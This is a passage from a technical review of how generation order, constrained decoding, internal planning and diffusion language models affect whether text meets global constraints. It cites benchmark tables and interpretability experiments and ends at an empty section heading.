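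The mathematics task is the closest of these to a test of reasoning. Enforcing the format changed accuracy by only 0.3 points for Dream and by 0.4 points in the other direction for LLaDA-8B. But the format applied only to expressions between two special markers, and the models could write any text around them. The result suggests that a format does little harm if it leaves room for reasoning. The task did not test formats that allow only a short answer, where a model has no room to write intermediate steps and may have to write fields in an unhelpful order.

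Ray's test of meeting requests, in which enforcement nearly halved the share of correct entries, is a warning about such strict formats. Token masking may itself cause part of such a loss. Li and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, with a checker that blocked code with type errors, such as adding a number to a list. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

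| Model and test | Free | Token masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B, MBPP | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B, MBPP | 48.7% | 45.9% | 47.7% |

For Qwen, the rule helped once the model could go back, so the small loss under token masking came from the masking rather than the rule. For the other two models, some of the loss remained even when they could go back. Li and colleagues attribute this to the checker. A program that passes all its tests should also pass the checker, so the checker must have rejected some correct programs.

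All these models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models probably break formats less often without token masking, so masking should change their output less, and both help and harm less.

### What this says about order

With an exact checker, a left-to-right model and a diffusion model can both guarantee validity, so generation order alone doesn't decide whether an output meets a formal constraint. But order affects how much token masking distorts the probabilities of valid outputs. In the five-bit example, the first bit determines how many bits the program has to block later. If the model writes that bit first, 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The probability falls to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 if the model writes that bit second, third, fourth or last. The correct value is 1/17, so the last two orders come close, but none is exact. If the rule instead applied to strings that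 end in 0, left-to-right order would be one of those that come close.

The layout of the output also affects how much information the checker has to store. Dang and colleagues describe a function with inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call must include at least one matching pair. If all the x inputs come first, a standard automaton has to record which of them were present, which for 20 pairs means about a million possible combinations. If each y directly follows its x, the automaton only has to record whether the current x is present and whether a complete pair has already occurred.

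A constraint can also change which blank a diffusion model should fill next. Dang and Ermon compared two ways of choosing the blank when LLaDA generates function calls in Python format. Choosing by the model's confidence before applying the constraint made 58.7% of the calls correct, slightly fewer than the 60.1% without any constraint. Choosing by its confidence after applying the constraint raised this to 71.4%. For the same calls in JSON, the choice made almost no difference.

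Diffusion models, which can generate tokens in a flexible order, did not outperform left-to-right models on function calls. With constraints, Dream scored 69.7% and LLaDA scored 64.0% on the harder part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The leaderboard lists 70.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 80.1% for Qwen3-8B, which both generate left to right. The models also differ in training, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of order.

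Blocking works only if a program can tell whether a valid ending still exists. For Sudoku, this amounts to solving the puzzle, and Dang and Ermon left the rules for rows, columns and boxes out of their automaton because including them would have made it exponentially larger. A simpler checker could block repeated digits but would miss many dead ends. The model would then have to avoid those dead ends by choosing a good order or working in notes first, or escape them by revising.

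## Do models prepare for later tokens before they write them?

A model that writes from left to right could still avoid dead ends without notes or revision if its network computed what the rest of the text required before choosing each token. In theory, a perfect next-token predictor does this. Researchers have found models preparing a particular word a few tokens ahead, and special training has improved planning on puzzles with answers of up to 70 tokens. None of this evidence concerns constraints on long documents.

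### What a perfect next-token probability contains

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares autoregressive models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the text's score.

For texts of limited length, every such model has an exact autoregressive equivalent. Suppose R is the sum of a score r for each token, given the text before it. (If only the complete text has a score, all of it can go to the last token.) After a text s, the equivalent autoregressive model gives each possible next token y the score

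q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, j))

Here s + y is the text with y added, and the sum runs over every possible next token j. For the end marker, q equals r. The model computes each token's probability by dividing its exp(q) by the sum of exp(q) over all tokens.

V combines the scores of all possible continuations. In the three-price invoice that starts with its total, suppose every valid invoice scores 0 and every invalid one scores minus infinity. Then exp(V) is the number of valid ways to finish the invoice. This number is 27 at the start and 7 after a total of 6, so the correct probability of that total is 7/27. A model that gives the first token the right probability has therefore already accounted for all the prices that follow. In exact constrained decoding, the chance of a valid ending plays the same role as V.

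Calculating q directly from r takes work that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training never does this calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that next-token training and energy-based training have the same lowest possible loss, and that the best next-token model is equivalent to the best energy-based one. They confirmed this with tiny networks and artificial texts short enough for exact calculation.

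The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for good complete answers and penalise it for moving too far from its original probabilities. Ideally, each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rewarding invoices that add up should therefore change the probabilities of the first token as well as the last.

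However, the proof treats q as a table with a separate entry for every possible beginning of a text. A real network has to compute V from the text so far, and Lin and colleagues proved that for some constraints no network of feasible size can do this. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has to represent both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures, but they leave open how much harder this makes q to learn than R.

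They show that an imperfect network's divergence from the intended distribution is at most 2T times the largest error in q, where T is the maximum length in tokens. With 1,000 tokens and errors of at most 0.001, the bound is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. With 10,000 tokens, the errors would have to be at most 0.0001 to give the same bound.

Bachmann and Nagarajan observed that next-token training can fail to teach planning. Blondel and colleagues conclude that this happens because the lowest loss is hard to reach, not because of the objective itself. The path-finding experiments of Trainin and colleagues fit this view, since left-to-right models learned to look ahead when they had enough different examples.

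### Preparation and by-products

When a transformer processes a token, it stores intermediate results that it can read at later positions. Researchers can partly predict later tokens from these results, but this alone doesn't show that the network prepares for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it may help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. For example, recognising that a text is about a court case helps predict the next word and many words after it.

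To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Normally, training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors on later tokens. Their "myopic" training blocks those adjustments, so the network learns to compute at each position only what helps predict the next token, although later positions can still read the results. The resulting increase in loss measures how much pre-caching helps.

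They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability p, it instead has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A small network can do this well only if it has already computed the function for each number. When p was 1%, each of these results had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained network computed them anyway and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

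Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks of the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit in this small model. In tests on models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, so these experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances.

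Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) propose another explanation, which they call circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network also keeps track of squares that don't affect the next move, and they measured how much each kind of training signal had contributed to that tracking. The 95% confidence interval was 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing and 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching. Information about the future can therefore appear in a network mainly as a by-product, so researchers have to change that information to find out whether the network uses it.

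### Changing a planned rhyme

Rhyming couplets suit such experiments because the first line restricts the last word of the second. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an additional network to break the model's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) later extended the experiment to other models.

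When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a" disappeared along with "rabbit", so the planned word had also influenced the words before it. The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

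*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). A model that meets only the first condition may still write text that leaves it no good way to continue.

In the paper's simplest test, a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to choose "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always preferred "a". Switching off the features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently had the beginnings of the same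 mechanism.

Couplets showed much less backward planning. Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the sound it needed from the first line only near the end. When the researchers changed the stored rhyme, the model used the new one about 40% of the time, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. But those new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers restored the line's original words and kept the rhyme changed, the model still ended the line with the new rhyme about as often.

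Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference to the activity at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

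The two studies can both be right, because a model can steer a line towards a rhyme without planning much in advance. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, changing the rhyme turned "enduring every trick" into "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" lead naturally to "rain", but the model needs to represent "rain" only a few words before the end. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, two attention heads, which copy information between positions, accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. They mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

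### Remembering a plan or looking back

A rhyming model may not need to store a plan, because the word it has to rhyme with is still in the text. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme word from the network's activity. In the largest model of each of three families, the classifiers did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

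Replacing the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters produce the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, although the classifiers could detect the rhyme there. These models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

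This weakens part of the evidence from Maar and colleagues. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line may change the model's representation of what it has to rhyme with, rather than a word it has already chosen. Changes at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't show a pronounced effect.

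The article test is harder to explain this way, because the answer isn't in the text yet. When Maar and colleagues changed a model's internal answer from a noun that needs "an" to one that needs "a", the article changed to "a". This happened in all 23 models, so models commonly do some preparation outside poetry, at least for the next word or two.

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The classifiers predicted rhyme words much better, even though these also came about eight tokens after the line break on average. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in artificial data. In text generated from a grammar, the network's activity before it wrote anything mainly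 contained information about the next few tokens. In longer path-finding problems, it also contained a good deal of information about later points on the path.

### Training a network to look further

An early method, described in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023), uses an ordinary model to sample several possible continuations before each token. Additional layers process these together with the text so far to predict the next token. The system then discards the continuations.

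The lookahead network was tested on lists of true and false values for 50 random logical formulas, where lists that violated fewer parts of a formula were more probable. A network with three ordinary layers and one lookahead layer had a loss of 0.476, which matched an ordinary network with five layers and was better than the 0.486 of one with four. On some other tasks, the lookahead network seemed to benefit only from the extra computation, not from the continuations. Drawing several continuations for every token also takes a lot of computation.

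Multi-token prediction instead trains the network to predict several of the following tokens at each position, not only the next one. This could help with path-finding. For the path 63, 44, 7, 52, a network that has to predict all three later points from 63 can learn the easy end of the path first and use it to find 44. But multi-token prediction isn't always necessary for this, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* found considerable information about later points on long paths after both next-token and multi-token training.

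Developers also use multi-token prediction to generate text faster. *Your LLM Knows the Future*, a paper from Apple, trained existing models to propose several tokens at once, which made them nearly five times faster on code and mathematics and almost 2.5 times faster on general chat, without a loss of quality. Much of a program or calculation is routine, so a model can gain this speed by predicting the easy tokens. The speedup is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can foresee the few choices on which a global constraint depends.

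Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, train a model to look ahead during generation as well. Their method, latent lookahead, works as follows:

1. At selected positions, the model pauses before it writes the next token.
2. It feeds its internal result back in as if it were another token, and repeats this for a set number of steps. It doesn't choose any words during these steps.
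3. Training teaches the first hidden step to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on.
4. The hidden steps can all read each other, so what the model works out about a later token can change its prediction for the next one.
5. The model draws the next token from the first hidden step and continues.

In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row allows only 3. If the model predicts the later cell in a hidden step, it can rule out 3 for the first cell before writing anything.

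Noci and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with a model that received additional "pause" tokens, which provide more computation but no training in lookahead. ProsQA is a set of logic questions that require a search through several statements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with four rows | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
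| Sudoku with nine rows | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the small Sudokus, extra computation alone accounted for about half of the gain. On the large ones it didn't help, so the whole gain came from the lookahead method. The model used 70 hidden steps for the large puzzles, as many as the answer had tokens, but still failed on almost two thirds of them. The improvement on mazes was small.

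Seventy hidden steps require about as many passes through the network as writing 70 tokens of notes. Their advantage is that the model doesn't have to settle on one possibility at each step, and Noci and colleagues found signs that a single hidden step can represent several at once. A disadvantage is that people and programs can't read and check hidden steps as they can written notes.

### From one rhyme to a long document

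The clearest intervention experiments on ordinary language models test whether the model prepares for a word one to about ten tokens ahead. Latent lookahead extends to 70 tokens, but only in small puzzles that researchers specially trained the model to solve. A report of several thousand tokens is much longer than these cases and also differs from them in other ways.

To write a rhyme, a model needs to prepare only one word, and many words would work. But an opening summary may have to agree with 20 figures in later chapters. If the model had an independent 95% chance of preparing each figure correctly, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some of the figures may also need long calculations, and the model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the first one.

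A standard transformer also can't make a random choice in advance and store it in a hidden plan, because its stored results depend only on the visible text. If "rabbit" and "habit" are equally good, the network can represent both, but the randomly sampled words in between determine which one it will use. It could follow a fixed rule and always choose "rabbit", but its output would then be less faithful to the distribution it is meant to reproduce. Unlike written notes, internal planning therefore can't get around the theorems on factoring and one-way functions.

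The experiments may underestimate how much current models prepare. All the language models tested are much smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, and in several of the studies larger models prepared more. Long documents also require less foresight than their length suggests, because a model can attend to a finished summary while it writes each chapter, much as Qwen3-32B attends to the word it has to rhyme with.

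## Do flexible-order models keep their advantage on ordinary text and code?

Models that chose their own order solved far more Sudokus than left-to-right models of similar size, but large diffusion models have not shown a comparable advantage on ordinary text and code. They usually score somewhat lower than similar autoregressive models. On mathematics and code, the one large model that researchers measured still fills its blanks in nearly left-to-right order. The main benefit of diffusion at this scale is speed, which comes from parallel decoding rather than the order of generation.

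### Diffusion models in late 2026

Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026). Google DeepMind made it by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for each token. This further training used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

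DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens from left to right. Each block starts as random tokens, whereas a masked diffusion model starts with blanks. At each step, the model predicts the whole block, keeps its most confident predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It can therefore revise any token in the current block, but not in finished blocks. Each block takes about 12 steps, so the model generates roughly 20 tokens per pass through the network.

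The newest LLaDA models, version 2.2, have 16 or 100 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Reference. They can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) notes that they make these edits to drafts inside a block, then pad or cut the block to restore its length.

Mercury 2, from the start-up Inception Labs, is a closed diffusion model that reasons before it answers. Inception says the model generates 1,009 tokens per second and is comparable in quality to other models built for speed, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

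Google compared these families, using LLaDA2.1 because version 2.2 was not in its tests. It also ran DiffusionGemma's own weights from left to right, one token at a time. These are scores with reasoning turned on where the model offers it:

| Test | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | LLaDA2.1 (100 billion) | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
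| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | not given | 97.0 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |

The speeds come from different hardware, and Gemma 4's includes a method for proposing several tokens at once.

On 19 of the 20 tests in the full comparison, DiffusionGemma scored higher when it generated text from left to right. The exception was IFEval, where the difference was 0.2 points. Of these tests, IFEval comes closest to testing global constraints, but all its scores are so high that it barely distinguishes the models.

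This comparison uses the same weights but changes more than the order. The left-to-right runs produced one token per pass instead of about 20, and each token could attend only to earlier ones. Their outputs were also longer, averaging 5,184 tokens compared with 4,001, which gave the model more room to reason. Google had also trained the diffusion mode to finish in few steps, which it acknowledges reduces quality somewhat.

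Flexible generation alone did not enable DiffusionGemma to solve Sudokus either. It solved none of Google's test puzzles until Google trained it on Sudokus, after which it solved 84.4%.

### Errors from filling several blanks at once

Suppose a sentence has two blanks for the name of a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. Taken alone, the first blank is equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second "York" or "Angeles". A model that uses parallel decoding to fill both blanks in one step draws the two words independently, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it fills one blank first and uses that word to choose the other, it never makes this mistake, whichever blank it starts with, so the error comes from parallel decoding and not from the order.

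Total correlation measures how strongly a group of tokens depend on each other. It is the sum of the entropies of the separate tokens minus the entropy of the whole group:

C = H(y₁) + H(y₂) + … + H(y_n) − H(y₁, y₂, …, y_n)

Each blank in the example has two equally likely words, so its entropy is 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because only two names are possible. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

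Zhong and colleagues use this quantity, C, as a lower limit on the error of parallel decoding. If a model fills a group of blanks in one step, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intended distribution is at least C, even with perfect training. The 2.5-bit minimum error for an invoice written in one step is the total correlation of its four numbers.

C also sets a minimum on the share of the model's outputs that are possible. If the model has the right probabilities for each blank taken alone, that share is at least 2^(−C). It is exactly one half for the city. For the invoice, the minimum is 17% and the actual share is 19%.

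DiffusionGemma uses a related rule to decide how many tokens to keep. It sorts its predictions from most to least certain and keeps as many as it can while the entropies of all but the last kept token sum to at most 0.1. This sum is an upper limit on the total correlation of the kept tokens, because their joint entropy is at least that of the most uncertain one. With the two city blanks, the model can keep one word but not both, so "New" is already in place when it predicts "York" or "Angeles". Almost certain tokens add very little to the sum, so the model can keep many of them at once.

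The rule protects the output only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Google says that using so few steps can, in rare cases, cause stuttering, such as an endlessly repeated "the".

Zhong and colleagues looked at which tokens LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter model, most often fixes together. These tokens were mainly line breaks, punctuation, the brackets and quotation marks of data formats, and stock phrases. The surrounding text nearly determines such tokens, so they depend little on each other.

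### Scores on 58 benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues compared eight diffusion models with autoregressive models on 58 benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, language understanding, programming and the use of software tools. They ran all the models they could through the same procedure. For LLaDA2, they also varied the block size. The table gives some of the results for LLaDA2-flash and two Qwen3 models, with the total number of parameters in brackets:

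| Test | Qwen3-Next (80 billion) | Qwen3 (30 billion) | LLaDA2-flash (100 billion), blocks of 32 | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.42 | 96.51 | 96.36 | 96.13 | 62.85 |
| Math500 | 91.53 | 98.00 | 97.60 | 96.40 | 95.00 |
| MBPP (programming) | 94.82 | 86.86 | 89.14 | 86.62 | 42.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.23 | 47.36 | 42.51 | 42.73 | 18.56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 96.84 | 87.20 | 87.91 | 86.75 | 42.13 |

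Zhong and colleagues conclude that diffusion models still trail autoregressive models of comparable size. LLaDA2-flash's results support this, since it performed about as well on these tests as a Qwen3 model less than a third its size. But the smaller LLaDA2-mini, with 16 billion parameters, had mixed results against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, scoring higher on Math500 (93.70 to 88.85) and LiveCodeBench (31.72 to 29.46) and lower on MMLU (80.58 to 84.67). Differences in training data could explain gaps of this size in either direction.

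Some individual scores are also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.16 on one version of the programming test HumanEval and 25.00 on another, probably because the automatic check rejected correct programs. Zhong and colleagues say their strict answer matching can produce lower scores than the developers report, and recommend using the figures only for comparisons within the study.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the sharp drop with blocks of 128 tokens to parallelism. A larger block gives the model more freedom over the order in which it fills positions, but it also lets the model fix more tokens at once, because LLaDA2 accepts every prediction above a certain confidence.

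Their results for another model, openPangu-7B, partly support them. It scored 18.90 on HumanEval with blocks of 32 and parallel decoding, and 67.68 when it considered four positions at a time and kept only the most certain token. But the same change lowered its Math500 score from 48 to 36. The change also reduced both the parallelism and the choice of order, so the scores can't show how much either one matters.

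### How close the order is to left to right

To examine the order itself, Zhong and colleagues recorded the step at which LLaDA2-flash fixed each token. They calculated two numbers. Average finalisation parallelism is the number of tokens divided by the number of steps that fixed at least one of them, so it is 1 for an autoregressive model. Kendall's τ (tau) compares every pair of tokens:

τ = (pairs fixed in left-to-right order − pairs fixed in reverse order) / all pairs

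τ is 1 for strict left-to-right order and −1 for strict right-to-left order. For example, if a model fixes four tokens in the order first, third, second, fourth, five of the six pairs are in left-to-right order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

LLaDA2-flash had a τ above 0.8 within its blocks on mathematics, reasoning and programming. It wrote the blocks from left to right, so its order over a whole answer was even closer to that of an autoregressive model. In an answer of ten 32-token blocks, a τ of 0.8 within every block corresponds to about 0.98 overall.

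Even these figures may overstate how often the model departs from left-to-right order. Two tokens fixed in the same step count as neither in order nor reversed, which lowers τ. A model that filled a block of 32 tokens strictly from left to right, four at a time, would have a τ of only 0.90. Zhong and colleagues intended the two measures to separate order from parallelism, but τ also depends partly on parallelism.

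The generation order was more flexible on language understanding and tool use. It was also more flexible at transitions in the text, such as between the reasoning and the final answer or between two paragraphs. In the last block, the model tended to place the end marker early and then fill in the text before it.

A flexible order can be a bad sign. When the model started repeating itself, τ dropped to nearly zero and parallelism rose to five to seven times its normal level.

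### One attempt and many attempts

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of order. They used the same network for both orders and generated 256 tokens in 256 steps, which ruled out parallel decoding. In one condition, the model always filled the leftmost blank. In the other, it filled the blank it was most certain about, working within blocks of 32 tokens. They tested LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct on GSM8K, Math500, HumanEval and MBPP.

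They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If n attempts include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

On a single attempt, the flexible order was competitive with left-to-right order and in many cases better. As the number of attempts grew, left-to-right order did better. With 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, LLaDA-Instruct solved 21.3% of the problems (35) only when generating from left to right and 0.6% (1) only when using the flexible order.

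Ni and colleagues also varied the block size on HumanEval. A block of one token leaves the model no choice of order, and larger blocks give it more freedom. Pass@k fell steadily as the blocks grew, whether the model had 8, 32 or 128 attempts. The model still fixed one token per step, so parallel decoding can't explain this decline, though it could explain the results of Zhong and colleagues.

Ni and colleagues' proposed explanation concerns words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", where the model is often uncertain because several lines of argument could follow. A left-to-right model has to choose a word before it continues, so different attempts take different directions. In the flexible order, the model skips the uncertain word and first writes easier text further on. That text largely determines which word fits when the model returns. On Math500, the entropy at such words was much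 lower in the flexible order than in left-to-right order, although the average over all tokens was similar.

This can improve results on a single attempt but worsen them over many. Suppose one method always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first method does better, solving 50% compared with 40%. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%.

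When a system has an exact checker, variety is useful because only one of many outputs has to be valid. Without a checker, the first attempt has to be right, and these experiments give no reason to avoid flexible order. The lack of variety is still a loss of fidelity if the model gives too little probability to good outputs.

The results also cover only one way of choosing the order. A rule that filled in the uncertain connecting words early would still be flexible and might preserve more variety.

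Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model finds one, so Ni and colleagues used left-to-right order when training LLaDA-Instruct this way. The model reached 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on Math500. It could still decode in parallel afterwards, so training in left-to-right order does not rule out fast generation.

### A preference for neighbouring blanks

A model's certainty about a blank often reflects how close the blank is to existing text. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Decisions Matter* that filling the most certain blanks first tends to produce clusters of neighbouring tokens. An error then spreads to the tokens around it, and the result depends heavily on where the model starts. They improved results on reasoning and planning tasks by adding a small network to guide the first choices and making the model less likely to place end markers.

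*Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a U-shaped order, in which a model fills the beginning and end of the text first, then works towards the middle. One cause is that training texts follow fixed templates, which make the ends easy to predict. The other is that the model tends to fill blanks next to existing text. When the researchers placed a single space three quarters of the way through the row of blanks, the model also began filling the blanks around that space.

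Models also use nearby text better than distant text. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), masked diffusion models answered questions most accurately when the relevant information was close to the blank for the answer, wherever that blank was. Dream did better when the information was to the left of the blank, probably because its developers started from an autoregressive model.

These habits help explain why the same kind of model can work inwards from both ends in one set-up and almost from left to right in another. When a model fills in a block, the finished text lies to the left, so the easiest blanks are usually at the left end of the block. But closeness to finished text is a poor guide to which blank to fill first when the constraint is global. The total on a long invoice, for example, depends on prices that may be hundreds of tokens away.

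### Knowing what to write but not where

Programmers can write code out of order, for example by outlining a function before filling in its details. In *From Interface to Inference*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether diffusion models use this freedom. They ran six 7-billion-parameter versions of Dream, Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. At each step, the model filled one blank, which it selected by one of three certainty rules, in strict left-to-right order, or at random.

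The researchers then compared the structure of the finished programs. A parser turned each program into a tree whose branches represent parts such as loops, conditions and return statements. Two programs scored as more similar if it took fewer changes to turn one tree into the other. For each program written in a certainty-based order, the researchers found the closest match among 32 programs that the same model had written from left to right.

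The matches were much closer than for programs written in a random order. This held even among programs that passed their tests, so other correct structures existed but the certainty rules rarely produced them. The similar results don't show that the model wrote the tokens in the same order, since it might reach the most natural program through several different orders.

The paper's explanation is "positional uncertainty". A function may need a final "return False", but the line it belongs on isn't settled until the model has written the rest. A masked diffusion model has to assign each token to a fixed position, so it splits the probability among several positions, and none of them gets a high probability.

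To measure this, the researchers add up a token's probability over all the blanks. This sum, its mass, is the number of times the model expects the token to appear in them. The localization score is the largest share of the mass that falls on one blank:

localization score = highest probability of the token at any blank / total over all blanks

Suppose "return" has probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 at four blanks and zero elsewhere. Its mass is 1, so the expected number of "return" tokens is one, but its localization score is only 0.3. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.9 at the next blank and zero elsewhere has a mass of 0.9 and a localization score of 1. Under the certainty rule, the model writes the bracket first, although "return" matters more to the structure of the program.

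Real models showed this pattern. Many of the tokens with the highest mass had low localization scores, and the models left them unwritten. The tokens they did write tended to have lower mass and a clearer place. When a separately trained network chose the order, the programs were still close to left-to-right ones, but the researchers could test only one such network.

FlexMDM, one of two remedies tried, can insert new blanks between existing tokens, so a "return" can move down as the code above it grows. Built from Dream-Coder with about 2.6 million training examples, it worked on several parts of a program at once and returned to unfinished parts more often than Dream-Coder did.

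The effect on accuracy was modest. On HumanEval, FlexMDM scored below Dream-Coder with four attempts (78.69% compared with 81.34%) and above it with 16. The pattern was the same on a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. On MBPP, FlexMDM was ahead on a single attempt with a suitable setting, and overall it matched Dream-Coder.

The other remedy, LatentMDM, chooses the order of whole segments, such as lines of code. It works as follows:

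1. The model predicts a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each missing segment.
2. A small autoregressive network turns every prediction into a provisional line of code, all in parallel.
3. The model keeps the line whose tokens have the highest average log-probability and discards the others.
4. It takes the new line into account and repeats the process.

Kim and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter version of LatentMDM on school mathematics problems whose solutions are short Python programs. On GSM8K, choosing the most certain segment next beat both left-to-right and random order by more than 6%. The three conditions used the same network and differed only in the order of the segments, so this is direct evidence that a flexible order can help outside puzzles. LatentMDM also beat an autoregressive model of the same size by at least 5.5% when both were given the same amount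 of time.

This result does not contradict Ni and colleagues' finding. A whole line contains its own connecting words and local details, so choosing between lines involves more of the meaning than choosing between tokens. But the network was very small and its programs were short. No one has yet shown that either remedy helps a large model make distant parts of a document agree.

### A test of headings and bullet points

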